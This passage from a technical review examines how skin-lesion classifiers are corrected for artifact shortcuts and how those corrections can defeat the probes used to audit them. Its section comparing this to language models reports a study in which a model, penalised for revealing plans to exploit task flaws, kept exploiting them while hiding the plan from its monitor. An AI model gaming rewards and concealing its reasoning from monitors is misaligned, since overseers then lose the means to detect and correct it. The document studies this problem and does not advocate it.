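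- Random changes: add noise to the patch and average the loss.
- Search: take seven steps towards the most harmful change and train on the result.
- Interval bounds: calculate a range that must contain the output for every allowed change, and train on the worst end of it.

Interval bounds cover every allowed change but become too loose in large networks. Heo and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

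This kind of training has its own theorem. Call an input covered if the network's loss on it is below some small value, and let C be the greatest distance, measured along x₂, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. Then

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2Cρ · δₘₐₓ · fₘₐₓ

where δₘₐₓ is the largest possible distance in x₂ and fₘₐₓ the largest output. This is an upper bound, and training can shrink it by reducing C, without making the function any smoother. If training covered every possible version of the patch, C would be zero and the output could not depend on x₂ at all. The theorem does not say how small C becomes in practice, and a search that misses the most harmful change leaves it large.

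The search becomes harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. In the linear example described earlier, random changes left many features with tiny weights that together still dominated the prediction. Adding the RRR penalty helps because it shrinks all the irrelevant gradients at once. In the experiment with digits and colour patterns, where half of every picture was irrelevant, accuracy was 67.6% with the search alone and 96.9% with the search and RRR. Because the pattern in each test picture matched a wrong digit, this is good evidence that a combined method can remove nearly all the reliance on a shortcut.

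The evidence from skin lesions is much weaker. The last column shows accuracy on the patched benign lesions after Heo and colleagues replaced each patch with a uniform colour similar to skin. They ran this test on only three of the networks.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Cancers | Worst group | Benign, with patch | Same images, patch removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 79.6% | 55.9% | 96.5% | – |
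| Random changes | 62.3% | 71.0% | 55.2% | 97.8% | – |
| Search | 65.4% | 71.7% | 64.4% | 99.0% | 62.2% |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 98.5% | 81.6% |
| Search + RRR | 69.6% | 70.4% | 67.5% | 98.8% | – |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 66.6% | 68.9% | 65.2% | 99.6% | 82.5% |

Combining search with RRR gave the best worst-group accuracy, 67.5% compared with 55.9% for ordinary training. A different threshold could account for most of this gain. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, raising the ordinary network's threshold until it did equally well on cancers and patch-free benign lesions would give about 69% on both. The combined method averaged 69.6% and 70.4% on these groups. It may have improved the network slightly, but worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show whether the classifier improved or its threshold was just better placed.

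The paired image test in the last column shows that reliance remained. When the patch was removed, the accuracy of the network trained with the search fell from 99.0% to 62.2%, so more than a third of the benign lesions it had recognised became false alarms. It scored a similar 65.4% on lesions that never had a patch, which suggests that its higher accuracy on patched lesions came almost entirely from the patch. The two networks trained with interval bounds lost about 17 points each. These figures varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 9.5 to 17 points, and without a neutral edit of the same size it is unclear how much of the loss came from the uniform filling. Heo and colleagues used the test to compare search with interval bounds and did not report it for ordinary training, RRR or CDEP, so it cannot show how much any method reduced reliance.

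Training on altered patches also shares a limitation with the two penalties. The masks exist only in benign images, so the network learns that a benign lesion stays benign when its patch changes. No cancer in the training images has a patch, so the loss never penalizes the network for classifying a cancer as benign because of a patch.

### Penalising concepts instead of pixels

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, moved the RRR penalty from pixels to concepts, so nobody has to draw masks. They grouped a network's heatmaps to find recurring artifacts, which a person then named. For each of 17 concepts (12 clinical and five artifacts), they estimated a CAV from 70 images with the concept and 70 without. They then replaced the network's final layers with a small classifier that receives only the 17 concept scores. A person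 writes one rule for the whole dataset, such as "do not focus on rulers", and training penalises the gradient with respect to that concept's score.

ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 dermoscopic images in five parts, was built to test this. In each part, a particular artifact appears in every training image of one class but in none of that class's test images. A network that has learned the artifact instead of the disease will therefore fail on that class.

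| Class and artifact | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | Concept scores with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, dark corners | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Benign, dark borders | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Benign, rulers | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Benign, hair | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Melanoma, gel bubbles | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

The rule improved accuracy in all five parts, but the 2.5-point gain for rulers was smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than 6 points.

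For dark corners, a change in threshold alone cannot explain the gain. The ordinary network recognised 23.5% of the melanomas without dark corners, and the corrected one recognised 85.0%. The two classes are equally common, so accuracy on benign lesions must have fallen from about 98% to 81%. Again assuming the scores follow bell curves, the best threshold for the ordinary network would have given about 76% overall accuracy, while the corrected network reached 83%. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore came from separating melanomas from benign lesions better.

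Yan and colleagues say the gain for gel bubbles was small because bubbles were a minor problem. Yet the ordinary network did as badly with gel bubbles as it did with dark corners. It also made errors in both classes, getting 56% of melanomas and about 65% of benign lesions right, so it seems to have learned little about the lesions. Training such a network to ignore bubbles leaves it with almost nothing else to use. The CAV for bubbles identified them with 100% accuracy in held-out images, but the correction was again ineffective.

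The result depended heavily on the type of final classifier. With dark corners, the same penalty gave 83.1% with an ordinary two-layer network but only 47.1% with a single linear layer, slightly worse than guessing. The cause may be the formula, which, as printed, penalises the gradient of the sum of the class outputs. A linear layer can bring that gradient to zero by giving the dark-corner score a weight of +5 for melanoma and −5 for benign, which leaves the diagnosis fully dependent on dark corners. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this in RR-ClArC by giving each output a random sign.

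ConfDerm also tests only what happens when the expected artifact is missing from one class. It doesn't test how adding the artifact to an image changes the diagnosis of a given lesion, and Yan and colleagues don't compare outputs on the same image with and without the artifact.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

All these methods need a value for λ or κ, and teams usually choose the one that does best on validation images, which normally contain the same correlation as the training set. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) examined how much this matters. They tested several corrections with little data and very strong correlations, and kept those correlations in the validation set. The corrections included RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, but not RRR or CDEP. They also included Group DRO, which trains on whichever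 group currently has the highest loss, and a method that adds edited images designed to change the network's decision.

Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't, and the one that uses edited images was the most consistent. But Delzer and Bender found the choice of settings unreliable because the validation sets contained so few images that broke the correlation. A handful of images could make one value of λ look best.

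The problem is worse for coloured patches in ISIC because no malignant image in the dataset contains one. Heo and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000 for RRR and CDEP and kept those that performed best on held-out images, but those images could not show whether a patch still makes the classifier miss a cancer. A team can fix this by pasting patches into some of the malignant validation images and choosing the λ that keeps those diagnoses stable without lowering the AUC on patch-free images. The final test then needs different patches and lesions, because the chosen λ may work only on the images used to choose it.

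## What happens when training targets the audit tool itself?

Explanation penalties lower the same number that an auditor may later take as evidence of success. Adversarial unlearning does the same with a probe's accuracy, changing the network's activations, or features, during training until the probe can no longer detect an artifact such as a ruler. The method is meant to remove information about rulers from the features so that later layers cannot use it for the diagnosis, but training can make that one probe fail without removing the information.

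### Training features to defeat a probe

The method needs a label for each training image that records whether the artifact is present, but it needs no masks. It works as follows:

1. Divide the network into early layers, which turn an image into features, and later layers, which turn the features into a diagnosis. Train both on the diagnosis alone.
2. Attach a probe that predicts from the features whether the image contains the artifact.
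3. For each batch of images, calculate the diagnosis error, D, and the probe's error, A.
4. Adjust the probe to reduce A, so that it detects the artifact better.
5. Adjust the later layers to reduce D.
6. Adjust the early layers to reduce D − λA, so that the features become more useful for the diagnosis and less useful to the probe.

Steps 3 to 6 then repeat. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the features and the probe performs the last step. It passes the features to the probe unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation.

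A widely used version is called Learning Not to Learn (LNTL). Another, Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), replaces the reversed gradient with a confusion loss. If p is the probe's probability that the artifact is present, this loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

It is smallest at p = 0.5, when the probe rates both answers equally likely. A reversed gradient has no such stopping point and can push the probe into giving wrong answers with high confidence. That would hide nothing, because an auditor could reverse the probe's answers.

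### Seven artifacts and a trap set

Bissoto and colleagues applied LNTL to a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers. The first two blocks produced the features, and the other two, plus a final layer, made the diagnosis. Seven probes, one for each artifact the team had annotated, took the same features as input. Each probe was a single linear layer. Training ran for 100 passes through the data on the diagnosis alone, then for another 100 with the probes attached and λ set to 0.3.

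They tested the result on a trap set, where artifacts and diagnosis are correlated in opposite directions in the training and test images, so a network that uses the artifacts does well in training and badly in the test. They also tested it on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. All figures are AUCs.

| Network | Correction | Trap set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
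| ResNet-18 | none | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | LNTL | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | none | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| ResNet-152 | LNTL | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Unlearning raised ResNet-18's AUC on the trap set only to about chance level, while erasing the background raised it to 0.624. The network corrected by unlearning reached 0.760 on the Atlas, so it had learned something about lesions. On the trap set, artifacts most likely still misled it often enough to cancel out what it had learned.

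The improvement on clinical photographs is uncertain. For ResNet-18 it was 0.024, no larger than the standard deviation of the corrected network's results across five data splits. The larger gain, from 0.634 to 0.701, is between two different architectures, so unlearning may not have caused it.

Bissoto and colleagues do not report how well the probes detected artifacts after unlearning. The probes may still have detected the artifacts in the features, or they may have failed to detect them while the classifier went on using them for diagnosis. Results on the trap set show that the correction largely failed, but they cannot distinguish these two explanations.

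The second explanation is plausible because the diagnostic layers could extract more from the features than a linear probe could. Suppose two activations, u and v, are each either +1 or −1. They have the same sign in images with a ruler and opposite signs in images without one, and all combinations are equally common. Both activations then average 0 in each group. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the averages are equal, no linear probe trained with a standard loss can do better than giving every image the same answer. But the product u·v is +1 in images with a ruler and −1 in the rest, and two blocks of a ResNet can approximate a product.

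If this is the problem, stronger probes should help. Bissoto and colleagues tried using deeper probes, attaching them later in ResNet-152, and training on the larger ISIC 2019 set, but none of these changes improved the results.

### One artifact at a time

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Skin Deep Unlearning*. They trained EfficientNet-B3 networks on ISIC images from 2017 and 2020 and treated ink and rulers separately. To make each artifact a strong shortcut, they removed the benign images that contained it and added many altered copies of the malignant images that did.

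They tested on the 130 lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed with and without ink. They also pasted rulers onto the plain images. They compared LNTL, TABE and a combination of confusion loss and gradient reversal (CLGR). The results are averages over six runs, and accuracy is measured at a threshold of 0.5.

| Artifact | Correction | AUC, plain | AUC, with artifact | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with artifact |
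|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | none | 0.990 | 0.902 | 90.3% | 85.3% |
| Ink | LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Ink | TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 92.8% | 83.6% |
| Ink | CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Ruler | none | 0.999 | 0.831 | 96.1% | 68.2% |
| Ruler | LNTL | 0.997 | 0.874 | 95.4% | 77.8% |
| Ruler | TABE | 0.992 | 0.938 | 95.5% | 83.5% |
| Ruler | CLGR | 0.999 | 0.958 | 96.3% | 89.9% |

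Unlearning clearly reduced the reliance here. Adding a ruler reduced the ordinary network's correct diagnoses by about 36 out of 130, but the CLGR network's by only about 8. Accuracy on plain images hardly changed, so general damage cannot explain the improvement. But no method removed the reliance completely, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei acknowledge. With ink, TABE raised the AUC slightly but lost more correct diagnoses than the ordinary network, although its accuracy varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

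Several differences in design could explain why these results look so much better than those of Bissoto and colleagues. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspect that the seven probes interfered with one another. In their separate experiment with ResNeXt-101, unlearning the imaging instrument with LNTL gave an AUC of 0.776 on the dermoscopic Atlas images, and unlearning ink with CLGR gave 0.758, but doing both at once gave 0.573. Other pairs of probes caused no such drop, so combining probes does not necessarily cause interference.

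The position of the probe may matter too. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei placed it after all the convolutional layers, at the same point as the single layer that made the diagnosis. The classifier therefore had no extra layers that could recover information the probe had missed.

The trap set is also a much harsher test. Suppose melanomas score 2 standard deviations higher than moles on average, and a ruler adds 2 standard deviations to any lesion's score. If every test image has a ruler, as in Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's test, the ranking does not change and the AUC stays at 0.92. If only the moles have rulers, as in an extreme trap set, their average score rises to match that of the melanomas and the AUC falls to 0.50, even though the classifier relies on rulers just as much. Neither team ran the other's test, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from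 the method and how much from the test.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei do not report the probes' accuracy after unlearning either. They show gradient heatmaps for one lesion, in which the highlighted pixels move from the ink back to the lesion after LNTL, and suggest that the network has learned not to use the ink. Their paired images are better evidence and contradict this, because ink still lowered the LNTL network's AUC from 0.991 to 0.957.

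### What a defeated probe leaves behind

Even if both teams had reported that their probes failed, a new probe might have succeeded. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversarial probe tried to detect the author's race. An earlier team had inferred the race labels from language and location. After 50 passes through the data, the adversarial probe's accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the unlearning appeared complete.

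They then froze the features and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% in a further test on tweets not used in the unlearning. Without unlearning, a probe reached 64.5%. The method therefore removed some of the information, but much less than the adversarial probe's score suggested.

A likely reason is that the features keep changing in response to the adversarial probe, so the probe is always adapting to an outdated version of them. A fresh probe trains on fixed features. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that race was hidden only in the features of the training tweets, by showing that fresh probes also succeeded on those tweets.

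Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Using five adversarial probes at once lowered the fresh probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. When race was correlated with sentiment, as an artifact is with a diagnosis, the fresh probe reached 60.6% after ordinary unlearning, and making the adversarial probe larger raised this to between 63.8% and 69.4%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing ways of erasing a concept from features are still vulnerable to nonlinear probes.

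A successful fresh probe proves only that the features encode the shortcut, not that the classifier relies on it. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, therefore tested whether a network's original final layer could still use the shortcut. They estimated the shortcut's direction within each class, tripled how far each image's features lay from the class average along that direction, and passed the altered features to the final layer. Four of their networks had been trained to make the shortcut harder to predict from the features.

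On three datasets of everyday images, this lowered those four networks' worst-group accuracy by 13 to 48 percentage points. The loss was only 2 to 3 points for a network retrained on balanced data, and random directions had almost no effect. Probes detected the shortcut about as well after the corrections as before.

The pattern was less clear when Lu and Ji added date stamps to melanomas in ISIC 2019. The largest loss, 31.8 points, occurred with a method that retrains only the final layer and does not target a probe. Tripling a signal is also artificial, so the test shows that a shortcut could return but doesn't measure how much it affects the diagnosis of an ordinary image.

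A fresh probe can also fail while the diagnosis still depends on the artifact. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, two sets of features can give a probe the same accuracy even though only one of them depends on the concept. As an invented example, let m be the evidence from the lesion, and let p be +1 if there is ink and −1 if there is none. Suppose the only feature is a single number, which is also the raw score for melanoma.

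| Image | m | p | Clean score, m | Score that uses ink, m + 0.5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without ink | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Melanoma with ink | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mole without ink | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Mole with ink | −3 | +1 | −3 | −2.5 |

Both scores put the four images in the same order, so a probe for ink that thresholds the score does equally well with either. Both also give the correct diagnosis for all four images. But only the second score depends on ink. With that score, a less obvious melanoma with m = 0.4 would score 0.9 with ink and −0.1 without it, so the network would miss it on unmarked skin.

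Training can even favor the score that uses ink over the clean one, because standard losses reward a wider margin. The images closest to the decision boundary are 1 unit away with the clean score and 1.5 units away with the score that uses ink. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can also happen under adversarial training, where the gain on the main task can outweigh the penalty for helping the probe.

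Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on text, using networks that did not initially rely on the unwanted concept. Adversarial training made one such network start to use it. Repeatedly projecting out the probe's direction had a similar effect in a test where the concept was sentence length, which they could change directly. At one stage of the projection, changing sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. They therefore recommend checking that a removal method does not make a clean classifier start relying on the concept.

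### When the artifact predicts the diagnosis

If the artifact and the diagnosis are correlated, defeating every possible probe is not the right goal either, because features that reveal the diagnosis also reveal something about the artifact. He and colleagues worked out what happens when a correction removes this information too.

The example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays labeled for pneumothorax, a collection of air around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which is the artifact here. About 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. Suppose a linear score is 0 for images without the disease and 1 for images with it, whether or not there is a tube. The average score is then about 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without.

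A linear probe fails completely only if these averages are equal. If diseased images still score 1 higher than healthy ones, the only way to equalize the averages is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77. A diseased lung with a tube then scores 0.23, barely above a healthy lung without one. The score did not depend on the tube before the correction, but it does now, in the opposite direction to the original correlation.

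He and colleagues observed this effect when they used a formula that equalises the averages to erase information about tubes. A linear classifier ranked a pneumothorax with a tube above an image with neither in 95% of comparisons before erasure and 61% after. Its overall AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

The erasure also left much of the information about tubes in place. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the formula, which the method guarantees. But the stronger of two new probes, which also received the diagnosis, reached an AUC of 0.771 at detecting tubes among images with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

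The theory also covers nonlinear networks. If the features are completely independent of an artifact that correlates with the diagnosis, any score computed from them that still carries information about the diagnosis must vary with the artifact among images of the same diagnosis. A better goal is to remove information about the artifact within each diagnosis. When He and colleagues did this with a linear method, the AUC for pneumothorax recovered to 0.865, although the stronger probe still reached 0.767. The approach also needs images with and without the artifact in every class, so it cannot work for the coloured patches in ISIC, which never appear beside a cancer.

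Adversarial training can harm the main task in image classifiers too. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) reports that it blurred the differences between the classes as well as those between colour and greyscale images.

### How much pressure each correction puts on the audit

The more directly a correction has optimised an audit signal, the weaker that signal is as evidence. The table lists corrections by how directly they optimise the signal, from most to least.

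| Correction | What it acts on | Evidence it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial unlearning | the probe's error | probe accuracy |
| Concept-gradient penalties, such as RR-ClArC | the output's slope along a CAV | TCAV score and size of sensitivity |
| Projection without training, such as P-ClArC | the activations' position along a CAV | scores and probes that use the same CAV |
| Artifact augmentation | diagnostic errors on images with added artifacts | tests that use the same added artifacts |

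Adversarial unlearning and concept-gradient penalties both train the network to produce a good audit result. In adversarial unlearning, the probe adapts as the features change, whereas the CAV in a concept-gradient penalty usually stays fixed. But the features also adapt to defeat that particular probe, so its failure is weak evidence that a newly trained probe would fail too.

Projecting out a direction guarantees that an audit along that direction will come back clean, so a clean result there is no evidence that the correction worked. However, projection does not train the network to evade the audit. Any reliance that remains outside the direction was there before the projection, and an audit that uses a different method can still find it.

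Artifact augmentation trains the network to diagnose lesions correctly despite the artifact, without using probes or heatmaps. This makes probes and heatmaps more independent as evidence, but not necessarily more accurate. Pewton and colleagues' heatmaps were misleading after augmentation with hard-edged dark corners, even though training had not targeted the heatmaps.

The order reflects the value of the evidence, not how well the corrections work. RR-ClArC often reduced reliance more than P-ClArC, even though its concept scores are less trustworthy.

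### The comparison with language models

Researchers have seen a similar problem when they train language models against a monitoring tool. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to exploit flaws in its tasks. After enough of this training, the model still exploited the flaws, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

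The same kind of selection operates in a lesion classifier, because training favours whatever lowers the total loss. When rulers predict the diagnosis in the training data, a network that stops using them loses useful information. It can keep that information and avoid the penalty by encoding rulers in a form that the probe doesn't detect. This solution has a lower loss, so training may find it even if nothing in the network resembles an intention to hide.

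A lesion classifier has no aims, so its hidden reliance is not deception, and the study of language models does not show how often it occurs. In adversarial unlearning, the gradient passes through the probe, so each step moves the features in a direction that makes the probe perform worse. By contrast, the language model was only penalized for text that the monitor had flagged. Training may therefore reach a probe's blind spots more easily than a monitor's.

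The most useful difference between skin lesion classifiers and language models is that a team can add an artifact to an image or remove it, so a paired image test can measure the classifier's reliance on it without a probe. Researchers have no equally simple way to add or remove a language model's plan to cheat, so they depend more on monitoring tools.

Some shortcuts in skin images are hard to edit too. When Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained networks to unlearn the imaging instrument, they had to use image size as a proxy for it and could not photograph the old lesions again with another device. They tested the networks on other collections instead. On clinical photographs from a hospital in Seoul, TABE raised the AUC of ResNeXt-101 from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered that of ResNet-101 from 0.704 to 0.617. These figures show how well the networks classified new images, but not whether their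 diagnoses still depended on the instrument.

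## Does reliance move to other features after a correction?

A paired image test can show that a classifier has stopped responding to rulers, but not what it responds to instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to rely on others, and that the usual evaluations test only for the known ones.

### Why blocking one cue makes the others more useful

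During training, an image changes each weight in proportion to its error, the difference between the predicted probability p and the label. Suppose a coloured patch lets the network give a benign lesion (label 0) a p of 0.02, so the image has almost no effect on the other weights. If a correction blocks the patch and p rises to 0.30, the image's effect on the weights for every other feature becomes 15 times as large. This helps the network learn about the lesion, but it also increases reliance on any ruler, hair or colour cast that predicts the label.

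Whether weight moves to other cues after a correction depends on how the cues occur together. In the earlier example, the patch and the colour cast always appeared together, and all the patch's weight moved to the cast. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses the case in which the cues are independent among images with the same diagnosis. If a cue agrees with the diagnosis in a share ρ of the training images, the best linear model lets it move the raw score up or down by log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Blocking one cue then leaves the weights on the others unchanged.

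The network can still make new errors. Suppose the lesion evidence agrees with the diagnosis 85% of the time, rulers 90% and patches 80%. The table shows an image in which the ruler points to the wrong diagnosis. Positive numbers count towards the right diagnosis.

| | Lesion | Patch | Ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | +1.7 | +1.4 | −2.2 | +0.9 |
| After blocking the patch | +1.7 | 0 | −2.2 | −0.5 |

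The diagnosis is now wrong because the patch no longer outweighs the ruler, whose influence has not changed. A fall in accuracy on images with misleading rulers therefore doesn't prove that reliance has moved to rulers. Such a move is plausible in dermoscopy, however, because a clinic tends to use the same camera, rulers and colour charts for years, so many of these cues probably occur together.

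### How much the surroundings reveal

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, measured how well a network classifies skin lesion images when the lesion is hidden. They trained Inception-v4 on 2,594 ISIC images, scaled to 299 × 299 pixels. In successive steps, they blacked out the lesion along its outline, covered it with a black box, and enlarged the box to at least 250 × 250 pixels, or 70% of the image. They made the same edits to the training and test images. In their 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the matching pixels of an average training image. All figures are AUCs.

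| Lesion | ISIC, real surroundings | ISIC, averaged surroundings | Tested on the Atlas, real surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Under a box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
| Under a box of at least 250 × 250 | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

The large box hid both the lesion and its outline, but the network still reached an AUC of 0.711. Blank images gave 0.5, as expected from guessing. Averaging the surroundings lowered the AUC to 0.598. The only information left was the position of the box and, for the largest lesions, its size. Just over half of the network's advantage over guessing therefore came from what was visible around the lesion.

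Networks trained on ISIC also reached 0.715 on the Atlas, so the cues carried over to another collection. Coloured patches and gel borders cannot explain this, because the Atlas has neither.

The experiment shows how much information around the lesion a classifier could rely on after a correction. It does not show that an ordinary classifier uses this information, because these networks never saw a lesion during training. Some of the information may be legitimate, since the skin around a lesion can provide diagnostic context, as Bissoto and colleagues point out.

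The seven artifacts that Bissoto and colleagues labelled do not obviously explain the result, since each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true. The network may combine many weak correlations into a strong one, or the cause may be differences that people can't see, such as small variations in equipment or procedure. They consider the second explanation more likely.

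A rough calculation supports their preference. If each artifact alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the artifacts were independent with normally distributed scores, seven of them together would give an AUC of only 0.63. It would take about 20 to reach 0.71.

Correcting for one known artifact can shift a classifier's reliance to another. The penalty in *Interpretations are useful* applied only to coloured patches, so a network that could no longer use them might have relied more on rulers, which also predicted the label. Neither the AUCs nor the heatmaps of patches would have revealed this shift.

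### Direct evidence from photographs of cars

The best-known evidence that reliance moves to other features after a correction comes from outside dermoscopy. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell urban types of car, such as sedans, from country types, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background, with an added object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. In the test images, each matches half the time.

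Li and colleagues then corrected networks using labels for only one of the two cues. For each cue, they report a gap, which is how far accuracy drops from a mix of images like the training set to images in which only that cue is misleading. Group DRO reduced the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the object gap grew from 11.3 to 26.9. They conclude that mitigating one shortcut amplifies the others.

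However, the object gap is a poor measure of reliance because it uses only images whose background matches the car. In the uncorrected network, that background helps outweigh a misleading object. After the correction, it no longer does, just as the patch stopped helping in the example above.

The published accuracies allow a fairer comparison. In the ordinary network, a misleading object lowers accuracy by 13 points when the background matches the car (from 99.4% to 86.5%) and by 54 points when it doesn't (from 83.2% to 29.3%), an average of 33 points. The last column of the table gives this average effect for the cue that was not corrected.

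| Cue corrected | Method | Gap for the other cue | Average effect of the other cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Group DRO | 11.3 → 26.9 | 33 → 41 |
| Background | Domain-independent training | 11.3 → 27.0 | 33 → 28 |
| Background | Subsampling | 11.3 → 36.4 | 33 → 38 |
| Object | Group DRO | 15.4 → 31.4 | 37 → 44 |
| Object | Domain-independent training | 15.4 → 36.1 | 37 → 38 |
| Object | Subsampling | 15.4 → 60.2 | 37 → 64 |

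Domain-independent training fits separate outputs for each value of the labelled cue, and subsampling discards images until the labelled groups are the same size.

The gap at least doubled in all six cases, but the average effect rose sharply in only one. In that case, subsampling balanced the objects, and the effect of the background rose from 37 to 64 points, so reliance did move to the background. Subsampling keeps only about a tenth of the training images here, so the network may have learned less about cars and relied more on the background, which networks learn first in ordinary training. In the other five cases, lost support explains most of the wider gap.

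Alavi found the same pattern in networks that distinguish cats from dogs. The images contained four inserted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Correcting one shortcut often lowered accuracy on images in which another indicated the wrong class. In 95% of the significant decreases, the corrected shortcut had indicated the right class.

Lost support can matter as much to patients as relocation, because the network may now miss a melanoma that it used to catch through a lucky combination of artifacts. But the two problems need different responses. Relocation is new reliance created by the correction, while the reliance that remains after lost support was already there, and the team needs to correct the artifact behind it too.

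Reliance does not always move to another feature after a correction. Li and colleagues also retrained the final layer of an ImageNet classifier on photographs with added watermarks. This reduced the accuracy lost to a watermark from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the background gap barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.3 points.

### Penalties that move weight onto a shortcut

A general penalty on a network's weights can increase reliance on a shortcut if it also applies to genuine features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied this with models that receive three kinds of input: concepts that experts have identified as relevant, genuine features that nobody has identified, and shortcuts. The penalties do not apply to the identified concepts, but they reduce the weights on both other kinds of input because the method cannot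 distinguish between them.

Suppose the outcome is u₁ + u₂, the sum of two unidentified genuine features, and a shortcut s equals the same sum in the training data. All three sets of weights below predict the outcome perfectly in the training data.

| Weights on u₁, u₂ and s | Sum of absolute weights (L1 penalty) | Sum of squared weights (L2 penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
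| 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The L1 penalty is smallest when the model uses only the shortcut, while the L2 penalty is smallest when it uses a mixture of features with the most weight on the shortcut. If the shortcut duplicated a known concept instead, the model could use that concept without any penalty and would put no weight on the shortcut.

Hong and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data support this. Every penalty worked when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts. When it also correlated with unidentified features, the L1 and L2 penalties increased the model's dependence on it. They also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the outcome. One method succeeded in all three cases, but it sets each penalty according to the feature's estimated causal effect. The researchers had supplied a value close to zero for the shortcut, which effectively specified it as the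 feature to suppress.

Hong and colleagues also state that an L2 penalty can only shrink a shortcut's weight. The example above contradicts this. If s contains a little noise, training without a penalty gives s a weight of zero, and a suitable L2 penalty raises that weight to about 2/3.

The experiments used synthetic numbers, coloured digits, text and intensive-care records. In neural networks, the penalties failed even when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts. For lesion classifiers, the results suggest that expert labels for structures such as the pigment network protect against shortcuts that duplicate those structures, but not against shortcuts that act as proxies for unlabelled features.

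### Measuring every known artifact before and after

A limited search found no dermoscopy study that measures reliance on several artifacts before and after correcting one of them. Yan and colleagues tested each part of ConfDerm only for its own artifact. Bissoto and colleagues targeted seven artifacts at once and used trap sets, but reported only overall AUCs. The closest study is the GAN study by Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, which counted the predictions switched by frames and by hair before and after adding synthetic lesions to the training data. But this addition did not target a particular artifact.

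The team adds each known artifact in turn to a set of clean lesion images. For each artifact, it records the average size of the change in the network's raw score, divided by the spread of the network's scores on ordinary images. These invented results are for a correction aimed at rulers.

| Added to the image | Before | Range over uncorrected networks | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.80 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.10 |
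| Ink | 0.30 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.31 |
| Dark corners | 0.25 | 0.20–0.32 | 0.55 |
| Hair | 0.15 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.24 |
| Colour cast | 0.20 | 0.15–0.28 | 0.50 |
| All five together | 1.70 | 1.55–1.85 | 1.70 |
| Neutral edit | 0.08 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.09 |

The correction brought the effect of rulers close to that of a neutral edit. But the effects of dark corners and the colour cast have more than doubled, and the five artifacts together move the score as much as before, so almost all the reliance has moved to other artifacts.

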